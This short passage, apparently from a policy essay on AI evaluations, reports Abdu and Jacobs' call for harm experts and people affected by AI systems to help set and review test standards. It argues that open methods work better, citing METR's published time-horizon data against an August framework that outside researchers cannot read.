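Abdu and Jacobs accept evaluations and expect proper standards to become part of how governments oversee AI. They want experts in the relevant harms, and people affected by AI systems, to help decide what the tests should measure and to review the results later. These people could take part while the tests are still rough, so the need for experience is not a reason to leave them out.

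Trying things out also works better in public. Outside researchers could find weaknesses in METR's time horizons because METR had published its data and code. Smaller developers and independent researchers cannot read the August framework, so they cannot spot any weaknesses it may have.
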